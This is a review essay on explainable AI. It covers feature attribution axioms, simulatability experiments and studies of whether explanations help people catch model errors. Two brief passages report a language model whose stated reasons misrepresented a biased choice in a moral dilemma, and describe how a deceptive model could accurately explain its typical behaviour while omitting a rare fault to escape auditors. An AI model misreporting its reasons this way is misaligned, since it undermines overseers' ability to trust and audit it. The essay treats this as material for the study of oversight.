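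With a single feature and a reference input of 0, completeness requires the attribution at x = 1 to equal f(1) − f(0). Every function in the table equals 0 at x = 0 and 1 at x = 1, so each gets an attribution of 1.

| Function | Attribution at x = 1 | Slope at x = 1 | Output at x = 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| x² | 1 | 2 | 1.21 |
| x | 1 | 1 | 1.10 |
| 2x − x² | 1 | 0 | 0.99 |
| 3x − 2x² | 1 | −1 | 0.88 |

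At x = 1, a small increase in x raises the output of f(x) = x and lowers that of f(x) = 3x − 2x². If x were an applicant's income and the output her credit score, a model that raised her score after a small pay rise and a model that lowered it could receive the same attribution. All four functions have the form x + c·x(1 − x), whose slope at 1 is 1 − c, so changing c can produce any slope there without changing the attribution.

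Integrated Gradients averages the slopes between 0 and 1. For 3x − 2x², the slope starts at 3, reaches zero at x = 0.75 and ends at −1, and the average is 1. Adding features that the model ignores doesn't change this result. *Feature Attribution from First Principles* (Taimeskhanov and Garreau, 2025) proves that when a model depends on only one of its features, any method that satisfies completeness and gives ignored features zero must assign f(x) − f(x′) to that feature.

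The plain gradient distinguishes the last function from the second, because it is −1 for the last and +1 for the second. It is also correct to give zero for the effect of a small change on the flat stretch of Sundararajan and colleagues' function, although they criticized it for this. The debugger could also run the model at 1.1. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining the task first and then querying the model directly, which makes repeated queries a natural baseline for any attribution method.

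### When an attribution can still be informative

The theorem concerns the worst case and doesn't establish how often attributions mislead people about the models they actually use. A defender can also reply that an attribution of 1 correctly answers the narrower question of how much higher the output is at 1 than at 0. An auditor sometimes wants to know this. If she suspects that an X-ray classifier relies on a hospital's typeface, she can use the same film without the lettering as the reference input. The total attribution then equals the effect of the lettering, though she could get that number by running the classifier on both films.

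With many features, the narrower question becomes harder to state. A feature's Shapley value is the average change from adding it, taken over all the orders in which features could be added, and few reviewers would think to ask for that. Bordt and colleagues compare explanations to statistics such as averages, which are useful only when people know what question they answer. They think counterfactual explanations meet this condition because they answer "What would need to change to get a different prediction?", but that feature attributions don't, because methods that all claim to measure importance give very different results.

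Another reply is that the theorem assumes a rich class of models, while a debugger may know that hers is simple. For a linear model, SHAP with independent features gives each feature an attribution equal to its weight times its distance from the average, so anyone who knows that distance can recover the weight. Knowing that the model is smooth also helps. In the one-feature example, if the slope never changes faster than K per unit of x, the slope at 1 must be within K/2 of the attribution. An attribution of 1 then guarantees that the output is rising at x = 1 whenever K is below 2. The slope of 3x − 2x² changes at a rate of 4, which is just enough to allow the slope of −1 in the table.

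Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) develop this idea for several kinds of explanation in *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*. They call an explanation informative if the set of models that fit both the prediction and the explanation is less complex than the set that fit the prediction alone. By this standard, SHAP is uninformative about decision trees in general but informative about shallow ones. Gradients are uninformative about differentiable functions in general, because the slope at one point doesn't limit what the function does a short distance away. They become informative when the slopes and their rates of change are small.

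Günther and colleagues conclude that unless a developer vouches for the model's simplicity, or for the explanation's validity in a region around the input, "current local post-hoc explanations are meaningless". This is too strong, because an attribution of 1 still rules out every function that doesn't rise by 1 between 0 and 1, even if the remaining functions are as varied as before. But their result does mean that the developer would have to show an auditor that the model is simple enough for its attributions to be informative.

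### Changing the axioms

Other researchers have responded to the known failures by revising the axioms, but they disagree about which to drop. Li and colleagues blame linearity. They found two four-player games in which ranking players by Shapley value gives the best possible order for adding them one by one, but in the sum of the two games, the Shapley ranking gives the worst possible order. Their methods drop linearity and efficiency. Taimeskhanov and Garreau keep linearity but drop completeness and the rule about ignored features.

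Neither revision resolves the one-feature example. Li and colleagues keep the consistency axiom, which still gives a lone active feature a score equal to exactly the change it makes, so it gets 1 for all four functions. Taimeskhanov and Garreau build a family of methods. The one they work through in detail averages the output over the other features, and it also gives 1 in every row of the table. It would give a second feature with no effect the model's average output instead of zero.

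*The Explanation Game* (2025) traces SHAP's failures to the usual choice of characteristic function, v. Létoffé et al. (2025) therefore keep Shapley values but redefine the scores in *Towards Trustable SHAP Scores*. They report that the new definition avoids all the known unsatisfactory results.

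## Do simpler models and clearer explanations help people predict what a model will do?

In simulation experiments, people try to predict a model's outputs, and researchers count how often they are right. This tests whether an explanation teaches people how the model behaves, which proofs about axioms can't settle. The ability to predict a model's outputs, called simulatability, is an attractive criterion because measuring it involves people and yields a number, and because someone who can predict a model might foresee where it will fail.

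### How researchers measure simulatability

In forward simulation, a person sees a new input and predicts the model's output. In counterfactual simulation, she sees an input, the model's output and an explanation of that output, then predicts what the model will do with an edited version of the input. In both cases, the explanation's benefit is how much more accurately she predicts with it than without it.

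Better predictions mean little if the explanation reveals the answer. LIME, a feature attribution method, approximates a model near one input with a simple weighted sum and reports the model's predicted probability along with the weights. A participant who sees a LIME explanation of the output she has to predict can read the answer from the explanation. Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, point to three earlier studies that tested people on the same inputs the explanations covered. In their own forward tests, they explained one set of inputs and tested people on another.

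People can also score well by doing the model's task themselves. If a classifier is right 90% of the time, someone who knows the right answers will predict 90% of its outputs without knowing anything about the classifier. Hase and Bansal therefore chose test inputs on which the model was wrong half the time, so that knowing the right answers would predict only half of its outputs. They also made participants predict every output, because letting people skip cases would make a method that explains only some of them look better than it is.

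### Apartment prices

Designers often expect a model to be interpretable if it uses few features or if people can see how it works. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) tested both properties in four experiments with 3,800 people recruited online. They registered their hypotheses in advance so that they could not fit them to the results.

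Participants estimated the prices of apartments on New York's Upper West Side with the help of a linear model. One version used two features, adding $350,000 for each bathroom and $1,000 for each square foot, then subtracting $260,000. The other used eight features, including the maintenance fee and the distance to the subway. Some participants saw the weights (a clear model) and others didn't (a black box). After rounding, the two versions predicted the same price for all but one apartment, so differences between the groups came from how the researchers presented the model.

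The first experiment had 1,250 participants, about 250 in each of the four groups with a model and 250 with no model. After ten practice apartments, participants with a model went through twelve more. For each one, they guessed what the model would predict, saw its prediction, and then estimated the sale price themselves. The researchers expected the clear two-feature model to be the easiest to simulate, and expected people to follow it more closely than the eight-feature black box on ordinary apartments. On unusual apartments, which the model overpriced, they expected the groups to differ but did not say how, because understanding a model might either expose its mistake or make people trust it more.

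| Experiment | Participants | What was new | Predicting the model | Following it on ordinary apartments | Correcting a large error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,250 | | Best with the clear two-feature model | No significant difference | Worse with clear models |
| 2 | 750 | Prices a tenth as high | Best with the clear two-feature model | No significant difference | Worse with clear models |
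| 3 | 1,000 | Own estimates before seeing the model | Not measured | No significant difference | No significant difference |
| 4 | 800 | A warning about unusual apartments, for half the participants | Not measured | Not tested | Worse with clear models, but only without the warning |

Participants predicted the clear two-feature model best, by a statistically significant margin (t = −12.06, p < 0.001). But transparency alone was not enough, since the clear eight-feature model was the hardest of the four to predict, even harder than the same model with its weights hidden.

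On ordinary apartments, people followed the clear two-feature model no more closely than the eight-feature black box (p = 0.5). They would have done better to follow the clear model, because its estimates were more accurate than their own.

To test how people handled a serious mistake, the researchers invented a one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms. The model overpriced it at about $1.5 million because it added $350,000 for each bathroom, regardless of the number of bedrooms. Participants who could see the model's weights stayed closer to this price than those who could not (p = 0.003). The groups did not differ significantly in how closely they followed the model on a less unusual, real apartment with one bedroom and two bathrooms.

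The second experiment repeated the first with prices closer to the national median, in case New York's had confused people, and the results were nearly the same. The third used another measure of how far people follow advice, called "weight of advice". If a participant first estimates $800,000, sees the model predict $1 million and settles on $900,000, she has moved halfway to the model's prediction, and her weight of advice is 0.5. This measure did not differ significantly between the clear two-feature model and the eight-feature black box either. It also didn't matter whether the researchers attributed the black box's predictions to a model or to a human expert.

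Unexpectedly, participants with clear models in the third experiment were no longer worse at correcting the large error. They had estimated all twelve prices before learning there was a model, which may have made them look at each apartment carefully.

### Did the extra information overload people?

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest that people overlooked the unusual number of bathrooms because the weights gave them too much to look at. They also suspected anchoring, the tendency to stay close to a number already in mind. In the first two experiments, participants could see their own guess of the model's prediction while giving their final estimate. Someone who could simulate the model well would have guessed a high price for the three-bathroom apartment, and might have kept their final estimate close to that guess.

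The fourth experiment removed that guess and used only the two-feature model. Half of the participants saw a red warning that an apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. Without the warning, people with the clear model again corrected its prices less than people with the black-box model did, so anchoring on their own guesses can't be the whole explanation. The warning moved participants' estimates further from the model's inflated prices. Among participants who saw the warning, the clear and black-box groups no longer differed significantly on either of two unusual apartments (p = 0.996 and p = 0.101).

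These results are consistent with the overload explanation but don't establish it. The experiment recorded people's prices and confidence but not what they noticed, and two weights and a constant are not much information to cause overload. People may instead have found the inflated price more reasonable once they saw how it was calculated, and a warning would counter that too. Whichever explanation is right, designers can easily try flagging unusual inputs and asking people for their own estimate before showing them the model's.

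Transparency did help Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues find the same model's weakness. They read its weights, saw that extra bathrooms would produce absurd prices, and used this to design the trap apartments. They were doing an auditor's job and had time to study the whole model, while their participants had only one apartment in front of them and no reason to suspect a fault.

### Which kinds of complexity slow people down

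If too much information is the problem, designers need to know which information to cut. *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation* (Lage, Chen and colleagues, 2019) varied three kinds of complexity separately. Its explanations were short lists of rules, such as a rule recommending dairy or vegetables when it is rainy. The researchers wrote the rules by hand to resemble the output of a machine learning system. The rules described which food or medicine suited various aliens, so participants could not rely on prior knowledge.

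Participants predicted the system's recommendation, checked a recommendation against the rules, or said whether changing one fact would change the result. The researchers recruited 900 people and analysed responses from the 367 who passed the practice questions and did not appear distracted.

New concepts slowed people down the most. Each one added about six seconds to the time people took to answer correctly, so going from one concept to five added more than 20 seconds. Each extra line of rules added only about one second. Repeating the same conditions in more lines had no significant effect. People were also 8 to 13 seconds faster when the rules spelled out a combination of conditions each time than when the rules named it once and then used the name.

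That last result is awkward for designers who shorten explanations by inventing terms. If the version with named concepts were shorter, a simplicity measure based on line count would favour it, even though people took longer to use it. Explanations built from learned concepts, such as the labelled features of a sparse autoencoder, might also take longer to use, but these experiments did not test them.

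None of the three kinds of complexity significantly affected accuracy. Lage and colleagues think this is because they told participants to put accuracy before speed, so participants took longer when the task was harder instead of making more mistakes. A reviewer with a minute per case can't always take longer, and might make mistakes instead. We can't tell from the experiments how much the rules helped, because every group had them. The rules were also a complete and accurate account of the imaginary system, which explanations of real neural networks rarely are.

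### Comparing explanation methods

Hase and Bansal tested five explanation methods on two neural networks that were small by today's standards. One classified sentences from film reviews as positive or negative, and the other predicted from census data whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. The participants were 32 undergraduates who had taken a course in computer science or statistics. They predicted the networks' outputs, received explanations and predicted again, giving 2,166 responses. Before they saw explanations, their predictions were correct about 63% of the time on reviews and 71% on incomes.

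The table gives the change in accuracy, in percentage points, after participants saw each kind of explanation. The last two columns regroup the same responses by type of test. An asterisk marks p < 0.05.

| Method | What it shows | Reviews | Incomes | Forward tests | Counterfactual tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | Weights for the most influential features | +1.0 | +11.3* | +5.7 | +5.3 |
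| Anchor | A rule under which the output rarely changes | +1.7 | +5.0 | +0.9 | +5.7 |
| Prototype | The most similar known example | +3.7 | +1.7 | −2.6 | +9.5* |
| Decision boundary | Edits that would flip the output | −1.9 | +5.3 | −0.9 | +2.5 |
| Composite | All four together | +3.8 | +0.3 | −2.1 | +7.4 |

Only two of the twenty changes are statistically significant, and neither would remain so after a standard correction for twenty comparisons. The estimates are uncertain by about ten points either way, so several of these methods could be quite useful or of little use. The prototype method also requires its own network, so its participants were predicting a somewhat different model from the one used with the other methods.

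Giving people all four explanations did not clearly help them predict what the system would do, which fits the suspicion that people can be given too much information. Yet participants rated the combination among the best when Hase and Bansal asked whether each explanation showed why the system "thought what it did". Their ratings were a poor guide to what they had learned. On film reviews, a rating of 5 out of 7 rather than 4 was associated with a change of between −2.9 and +5.2 points in the chance of a correct prediction. A developer who chooses a method by asking users which they like could easily choose one that doesn't help them understand the system.

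One of the test sentences shows how an accurate explanation can fail to help people predict a model's output. The network judged "A bittersweet film, simple in form but rich with human events" to be positive. Participants had to predict its output after an edit that replaced "bittersweet" with "teary" and made other changes. Anchor's rule was that the output would probably stay positive as long as "bittersweet" was present. The rule didn't apply to the edited sentence, which the network judged to be negative.

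### Language models that explain themselves

The models in these experiments were rule lists, a linear model and small networks. Language models can describe their own reasons in ordinary sentences, which ought to be easier for people to use. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) tested whether such explanations help, using 28 volunteers and GPT-4, a model from 2023. Each volunteer saw GPT-4's answer to a yes-or-no question and predicted its answer to a related one, first without GPT-4's explanation and then with it.

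With explanations, volunteers' accuracy in predicting GPT-4's answers rose from 61.4% to 63.4%, or about 15 more correct predictions in 700, while their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale. Explanations helped when they stated a rule that also answered the new question. But some volunteers abandoned a correct prediction because of a persuasive detail that was irrelevant to GPT-4's next answer. An overseer who becomes much more confident but hardly more accurate may well be worse off, because she will check less.

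The other recent studies replace the volunteers with AI models, which are cheaper and can make thousands of predictions. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, studied 18 models, including GPT-5.2 and members of the Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 families. Each model answered yes-or-no questions about, for example, whether a patient had heart disease, and explained its answer. Five other models then predicted its answer for a similar case that differed in at most two details, such as age and blood pressure. To compare models that were more or less predictable to begin with, the researchers divided the gain by the largest gain possible:

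(accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without).

If explanations raise accuracy from 70% to 79%, they gain 9 of a possible 30 points, a score of 30%. The 18 models scored between 11% and 37%, which corresponds to gains of 4 to 11 points. Some of the remaining error is unavoidable, because a model may answer the same question differently when asked again. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) raises this as a problem for tests of faithfulness that rely on a single run. Mayne and colleagues asked two models the same questions repeatedly and estimated that a perfect predictor would have scored 78% for one and 91% for the other. Both models scored about 35%, so randomness accounts for less than half of the shortfall from 100%.

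Between 5% and 15% of the explanations were highly misleading, meaning that all five predictors got the answer wrong after reading them. In one moral dilemma, GPT-5.2 chose to let a car kill four men rather than swerve into four women, and explained that it preferred not to intervene. When the researchers swapped the sexes, it chose to swerve, sparing the women again. Its stated principle would have misled an auditor looking for bias.

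Mayne and colleagues see a positive case for self-explanations, but roughly 90% of the gain in prediction remained when they replaced a model's explanation with one from a model in another family that had given the same answer. The model's own explanation was slightly better in all five families, which they take as evidence of self-knowledge. Most of the benefit probably comes from good reasons for an answer, whichever model writes them.

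*Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (Hong and Roth, 2026) also supports that reading. In its experiment, an AI judge predicted how three small open models would answer questions about a text. Seeing a model's step-by-step reasoning raised the judge's accuracy by 18 to 24 points, while seeing a justification written after the answer raised it by 3 to 4. But reasoning written by one of the models, Llama 3, added 24 points when the judge was predicting Llama 3 and an average of 18 when it was predicting the other two. About three quarters of the benefit therefore came from information about the text and the question. The experiment also tested readability directly. Quoting the most influential sentence in a fixed template added 10 to 17 points, while having a language model turn the attribution results into fluent prose added only about 2.

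### Can AI models replace the human subjects?

Hong and Roth's experiment with volunteers provides a direct check on whether AI judges can stand in for people. On average, explanations improved the accuracy of a weaker AI judge by about 30 percentage points and of a stronger one by about 15, compared with 2 for people. On the questions that people also answered, the AI judge agreed with them only about 60% of the time, when guessing would give about 50%. An experiment with only AI judges would have greatly overestimated the benefit to people.

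Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026), in *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, found a different weakness. Their AI simulators predicted the outputs of text classifiers, including one that assigned professions to short biographies. As in Hase and Bansal's study, each classifier was wrong on half of the test inputs. A simulator given only the task and the class names, with no explanations or examples of the classifier's behaviour, scored above 70% on several datasets. Always choosing the correct label would have scored 50%, so the simulator must also have reproduced at least 40% of the classifier's mistakes, perhaps because both made errors on the same ambiguous texts.

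Explanations changed these predictions little, even when the explanations differed greatly in quality. For the class "dentist", one method listed words like "teeth" and "dentistry", and another listed "professor" and "faculty" as evidence against the class. Both methods averaged 71.2% on the set of classes that included dentists. Explanations helped most clearly on hard tasks, such as distinguishing anger from annoyance, where simulators could rely less on what they already knew.

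Hiding the class names, so that "surgeon" becomes "Class 0", is meant to make the simulator learn from the explanations, but it lets the answer leak in another way. Poché and colleagues tested this with an explanation that contained only the class name behind each label. It beat every genuine method, because the hidden names now helped the simulator more than any knowledge of the classifier did. Separating explained inputs from test inputs doesn't prevent this leak.

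These simulators had at most 15 billion parameters and did not reason before answering. Stronger ones might use explanations better, but they might also solve the task better without them. Researchers still use models in place of people to evaluate explanations. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (November 2026) uses a trained model's simulation score to approximate how useful explanations are to people, citing an established correlation between simulatability and people's judgements of usefulness. But Hase and Bansal found no evidence of a link between people's ratings of explanations and their success at prediction.

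### Simulatability as a stand-in for oversight

Simulatability is a sound measure of whether people have learned how a model usually behaves, provided the participants are human and the set of test inputs is unbiased. It is harder to defend as a substitute for measuring how well people catch errors, because a reviewer can already see the output and needs to know whether it is right. In the apartment experiments, the clear two-feature model was the easiest to predict, but seeing its weights made people worse at correcting its largest mistake. Choosing a presentation by its simulation score would have been a mistake for that task. This evidence comes from laypeople using one linear model and a few odd apartments, but it is the only direct comparison among these studies, and it counts against using simulatability in this way.

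Prediction should matter more to an auditor, who wants to know what a model will do in situations that haven't arisen yet. But none of these experiments tested whether anyone could find a hidden defect, and an average score is a poor guide to rare defects. If a fault affects one input in a thousand, omitting it from an explanation lowers predictive accuracy on typical inputs by at most a tenth of a percentage point. A deceptive model could exploit this by describing its ordinary behaviour accurately and leaving out the exception. Mayne and colleagues acknowledge that the models they tested had no clear incentive to misreport their reasons, and that it is unknown how their results relate to models that do.

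Simulation tests would be more relevant to oversight if researchers drew test inputs from the cases an overseer worries about, such as a model's known errors, and reported those results separately. Even then, an auditor who can run the model on an input doesn't need to predict its output, so an explanation helps her mainly if it suggests which inputs to try.

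## Do explanations help people catch a model's mistakes?

An explanation would help someone reviewing a model's outputs one at a time if it exposed the wrong ones. Most experiments have found that explanations do this poorly. The clearest exceptions are explanations that make checking an answer easier than working it out.

### What an experiment has to compare

*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) measures overreliance as the percentage of a model's wrong outputs that people accept. If the model makes ten mistakes and a reviewer accepts eight of them, her overreliance is 80%. Underreliance is the opposite failure, rejecting correct outputs.

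An experiment on explanations needs three conditions: people working alone, people who see the model's output, and people who see the output with an explanation. Without the second condition, researchers may credit the explanation with an improvement that came from the output. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (2026) describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons read brain scans. They were right 82.5% of the time alone, 87.7% with an AI prediction, and 88.5% with a prediction and a heat map. The heat map accounted for only 0.8 points of the six-point gain over working alone, and its contribution was not statistically significant.

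The model's accuracy matters too. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) tabulates eight earlier experiments in which explanations had seemed to improve people's decisions. In all eight, the model alone would have done better than the person with its help. For example, people looking for fake hotel reviews were right 51% of the time alone and 75% with help from a model that was right 87% of the time.

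When a model is right more often than not, an explanation can raise people's accuracy just by making them more likely to accept the model's answers. Suppose a model answers yes-or-no questions, and its explanations make people 10 points more likely to accept any answer, right or wrong. If the model is right 80% of the time, people's accuracy rises 10 points on the questions it gets right and falls 10 points on the rest, for a net gain of 6 points, even though they are no better at spotting errors. If the model is right half the time, the gain is zero. Bansal and colleagues therefore want explanations to produce complementary performance, in which a person and a model together are more accurate than either alone.

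A person can be right to accept an output that turns out to be wrong. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) gives the example of someone who is right 60% of the time and has help from a model that is right 99.999% of the time. She should defer to the model when unsure, even though she will occasionally accept an error. Fok and Weld prefer to judge reliance by what a person could expect beforehand rather than by the outcome. An overseer still needs to know how many errors get through, but a high rate doesn't prove that the reviewers are careless.

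### Explanations and joint accuracy

Bansal and colleagues chose cases on which their model was about as accurate as people, to leave room for complementary performance. They recruited 1,626 people online and had about 100 in each condition after screening. Participants judged whether reviews of beers or books were positive, or answered reasoning questions from a law school admission test. The model was right on 84% of the reviews and 65% of the test questions. Participants earned a bonus for high accuracy, but on the reviews they could not earn it just by copying the model.

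The comparison group saw the model's answer and how confident it was, and other groups also saw explanations. For reviews, LIME highlighted influential words, or one of the researchers picked out a telling phrase. For law questions, the explanations were short arguments based on a test preparation book. Some groups saw explanations for the model's answer only, and others also saw explanations for its second choice.

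On beer reviews, people were right 82% of the time alone and 89% when they saw the model's answer and confidence, which was also better than the model alone. When they also saw highlights for the model's answer, they were right 88% of the time. No kind of explanation, even one written by a person, significantly improved on showing confidence in any of the three tasks, so poor explanation software can't be the only problem.

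Averaging hides two opposite effects. On beer reviews and law questions, explanations that argued for the model's answer improved people's decisions when the model was right and worsened them when it was wrong. For example, one review opened with praise and ended in criticism, and a participant who saw only the praise highlighted could easily stop reading there. On book reviews, however, explanations improved accuracy by about 5% when the model was wrong, perhaps because people found most of its mistakes obvious and learned to be wary.

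Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI Systems*, did find a benefit from explanations. They asked 102 people whether fat made up more than a given share of the nutrients in a photographed meal. Participants were right 46% of the time alone, 68% with a recommendation from a simulated AI, and 74% with a recommendation and an explanation (p = 0.02). However, only 19 people were in the group without explanations, and the simulated AI was right 75% of the time, so people who saw its recommendations and explanations did no better than the AI alone.

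The kind of explanation mattered most when the AI was wrong. The explanations were either a list of the main ingredients the AI had recognised or four photographs of meals it classed as similar. When the AI's recommendation was wrong, participants gave the right answer 63% of the time with photographs and 48% with lists (p = 0.01). When the recommendation was right, there was no significant difference. In one case the AI mistook churros with chocolate for sweet potato fries with barbecue sauce, an error people could notice by comparing the pictures.

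A test that is easier to run would have missed this. Buçinca and colleagues gave nearly the same explanations to 183 other people and asked them to predict what the AI would decide, which is a test of simulatability. Accuracy was 64% with either kind of explanation. The researchers suspect that a prediction task forces people to study the explanation, whereas someone deciding about a meal can ignore it. They repeated both experiments and got the same main results.

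### Explanations that should have raised suspicion

If people use explanations to judge outputs, a bad explanation should make them more doubtful. Chu, Roy and Andreas (2020) tested this in *Are Visual Explanations Useful?*, where 1,058 people guessed ages from photographs of faces. Those shown a prediction all got it from the same neural network, but the heat maps differed. Some were genuine maps of that network, computed with Integrated Gradients. Others came from a second network, which had learned a spurious correlation between age and background brightness. A third set was random and highlighted areas near the edge of the picture.

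People's guesses were off by an average of 10.0 years without help and 8.4 years when they saw only the model's prediction. The average error was 8.0 years with genuine maps, 8.5 with spurious maps and 8.7 with random maps. None of the maps made a significant difference, though the experiment was large enough to have a good chance of detecting a difference of one year. Introducing the model as a teammate called Pat, with a picture, also gave an average error of 8.0 years.

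The faulty maps did not significantly reduce trust either. Chu and colleagues measured trust by how close people's guesses stayed to the model's prediction. Some participants noticed that the maps missed the face but accepted the predictions because the ages seemed about right.

This experiment comes close to testing faithfulness as a criterion, because the maps varied in faithfulness while the predictions stayed the same. Errors were smallest with genuine maps and largest with random ones, as we would expect if the criterion were valid. But the differences could be due to chance, and even the largest, between genuine and random maps, is only 0.7 years.

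Clinicians might read explanations more critically than online volunteers do. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues recruited 457 doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 American states for *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (2023). The clinicians used records and chest X-rays to judge whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease had caused a patient's breathing to fail. They first worked without AI, then saw predictions from ordinary models for three patients and from deliberately biased models for three others. About half the clinicians also saw heat maps.

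One biased model rated pneumonia as highly likely in any patient aged 80 or over, according to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*. Its heat maps highlighted signs of age, such as low bone density, instead of the lungs. Another biased model always predicted heart failure in patients with a body mass index of 30 or more, according to a copy of the trial's registration on Syfrah.

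Clinicians were right 73.0% of the time without AI. Ordinary models raised their accuracy by 2.9 points without heat maps and 4.4 points with them. Biased models lowered it by 11.3 points without heat maps and 9.1 points with them. The maps reduced the loss from biased models by about 2.3 points, with a 95% confidence interval from −2.7 to 7.2. A useful effect is still possible, but even a gain of 7.2 points would leave clinicians about 4 points less accurate than without AI.

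Training might help. AuntMinnie's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy* reports that two thirds of the participants did not know that AI could be systematically biased against some groups of patients. People who don't know about such bias have little reason to read a highlighted collarbone as a warning.

Explanations can also make an error look more reasonable. In *Play MNIST For Me!*, Ford, Kenny and Keane (2020) showed 349 people a neural network's readings of handwritten digits. Some participants also saw the training examples that the network had found most similar. If the network had read a 6 as a 0, these examples might be zeros that looked like sixes. Participants used a five-point scale to rate how correct each reading was. Those who saw examples rated the network's mistakes as slightly more correct than those who didn't (1.82 against 1.62 in one experiment, and 1.40 against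 1.24 in the other). The examples did not reliably change ratings of correct readings. An earlier study by Kenny, Quinn and Keane found the same pattern.

These effects are small. Participants still knew the readings were wrong, and they were rating the network's answers rather than acting on them. A developer might want such examples because they point to misleading items in the training data, but they made the network's mistakes seem more excusable to people reviewing single cases.

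The table shows how accurate people were in the experiments that included all three conditions. For ages, it gives the average error, so lower is better.

| Task | Person alone | With output | With output and explanation | Model alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beer reviews (output includes confidence) | 82% | 89% | 88% | 84% |
| Fat in meals | 46% | 68% | 74% | 75% |
| Brain scans | 82.5% | 87.7% | 88.5% | |
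| Breathing failure, ordinary models | 73.0% | 75.9% | 77.4% | |
| Breathing failure, biased models | 73.0% | 61.7% | 63.9% | |
| Ages, genuine heat maps | 10.0 years | 8.4 years | 8.0 years | 8.5 years |

In every row, seeing the model's output changed people's accuracy more than adding an explanation did. When the model was biased, its output made people less accurate, and most of that loss remained after they saw the explanation.

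### When checking is easier than solving

Vasconcelos and colleagues think people decide, perhaps without noticing, whether an explanation is worth the effort of checking. If checking takes as much work as doing the task, many will accept the output. This account predicts that explanations will reduce overreliance when the task is hard and the explanation is easy to check.

They tested the prediction with mazes. Participants had to say which of four exits led out, with help from a simulated AI that was right 80% of the time, about as often as people were. The explanation was a highlighted path to the exit the AI had chosen. When the AI was wrong, the path went through a wall.

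In the first experiment, with 340 people, highlighted paths did not notably change overreliance on small or medium mazes but reduced it on large ones (50 by 50 squares). The researchers had expected a reduction on medium mazes too. A second experiment replaced the highlighted path with written directions, such as "left, up, right". People accepted more wrong answers with these directions than with highlights, and about as many as with no explanation.

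Both explanations described the same path and were equally faithful to the AI's choice. They differed in how much work it took to use them, so a faithfulness score could not have identified the useful one.

Further experiments supported the account. When the path turned blue after crossing a wall, overreliance fell to 0%, though only 15 people saw this version. Paying 50 cents instead of one cent for each correct maze also reduced overreliance, which suggests that people were choosing how carefully to check. The mazes were a favourable case, however, because every wrong answer came with a visible mistake, while a model's explanation of a wrong diagnosis may not contain such an obvious one.

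Fok and Weld generalize this, proposing that an explanation improves decisions to the extent that it lets people verify the answer. They compare useful explanations to certificates in computer science, which are solutions that are hard to find but quick to check. For example, it can take a very long time to work out whether the points in a network can be coloured with three colours so that no two connected points match, but anyone can check a proposed colouring one connection at a time.

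The same form of explanation can pass this test for one question and fail it for another. A highlighted sentence from a trusted encyclopedia shows where Einstein was born, but a highlighted sentence of praise doesn't show whether a film review is favourable, because the rest may be scathing. Similarly, one path through a maze proves that an exit is reachable but not that it is the nearest of three.

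Fok and Weld sorted 29 results from earlier experiments by whether the explanation let people verify the model's answer. All five results with verifiable explanations showed complementary performance. Only three of the other 24 did, and in those three, people did as well with the model's answers and confidence alone. Such a neat split is suspicious because Fok and Weld classified the results when they were already public, and because they describe verifiability as a matter of degree without giving a score that someone else could compute in advance.

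The clinicians' results are a fairer test of Fok and Weld's proposal because they appeared after it. Fok and Weld had considered a model that highlights something outside the lung when diagnosing lung cancer. They agreed that this should worry a doctor, but expected such warnings to help only rarely, because models often make mistakes for believable reasons and a model with a bad reason may still be right. A doctor who rejects the output must also then make the diagnosis from scratch. The small, uncertain benefit of Jabbour and colleagues' heat maps fits that expectation.

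The other experiments also fit reasonably well. Highlighted wrinkles can't confirm that a person is 43 years old. In the apartment experiments, a linear model's weights showed how it reached a price but not what the apartment was worth. Anyone can read a digit at a glance, so examples could hardly make checking easier. In the food experiment, photographs exposed some of the AI's mistakes, and people caught more of them. But the overall result fell short of complementary performance, so spotting some errors may not be enough.

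The benefit of catching a model's mistakes also depends on how well people can answer without the model. In an example from Fok and Weld, a model is right only 10% of the time, but its explanations let anyone tell which answers are right. Avery, who is 80% accurate alone, accepts the model's correct answers and answers the remaining 90% of cases herself, which gives 10% + 0.8 × 90% = 82%. Blake, who is 50% accurate alone, also catches every error but reaches only 55%.

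Fok and Weld accept that, if this proposal is right, faithfulness matters little for single decisions. A model might justify an answer differently from how it reached it, and the justification would still help a reviewer who could check it. To help in this way, an explanation only has to be true about the case. They don't extend the argument to debugging or auditing, where people need to know what the model is doing.

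### Explanations written by language models

Language models usually give reasons for their answers, and some link to sources. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) tested both features with 308 people. Each participant answered eight yes-or-no questions, such as whether more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil. Before answering each question, they saw a response from a fictional model called Theta, which was wrong half the time. The explanations came from ChatGPT and the links from Perplexity, an AI search engine.

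| Shown with the answer | Agreed with right answers | Agreed with wrong answers | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% | 44.5% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 47.7% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 52.6% |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% | 51.5% |

The last column averages people's accuracy on the model's right and wrong answers. Without explanations or sources, people agreed more with wrong answers than with right ones, because Kim and colleagues had picked questions that most people guess wrong.

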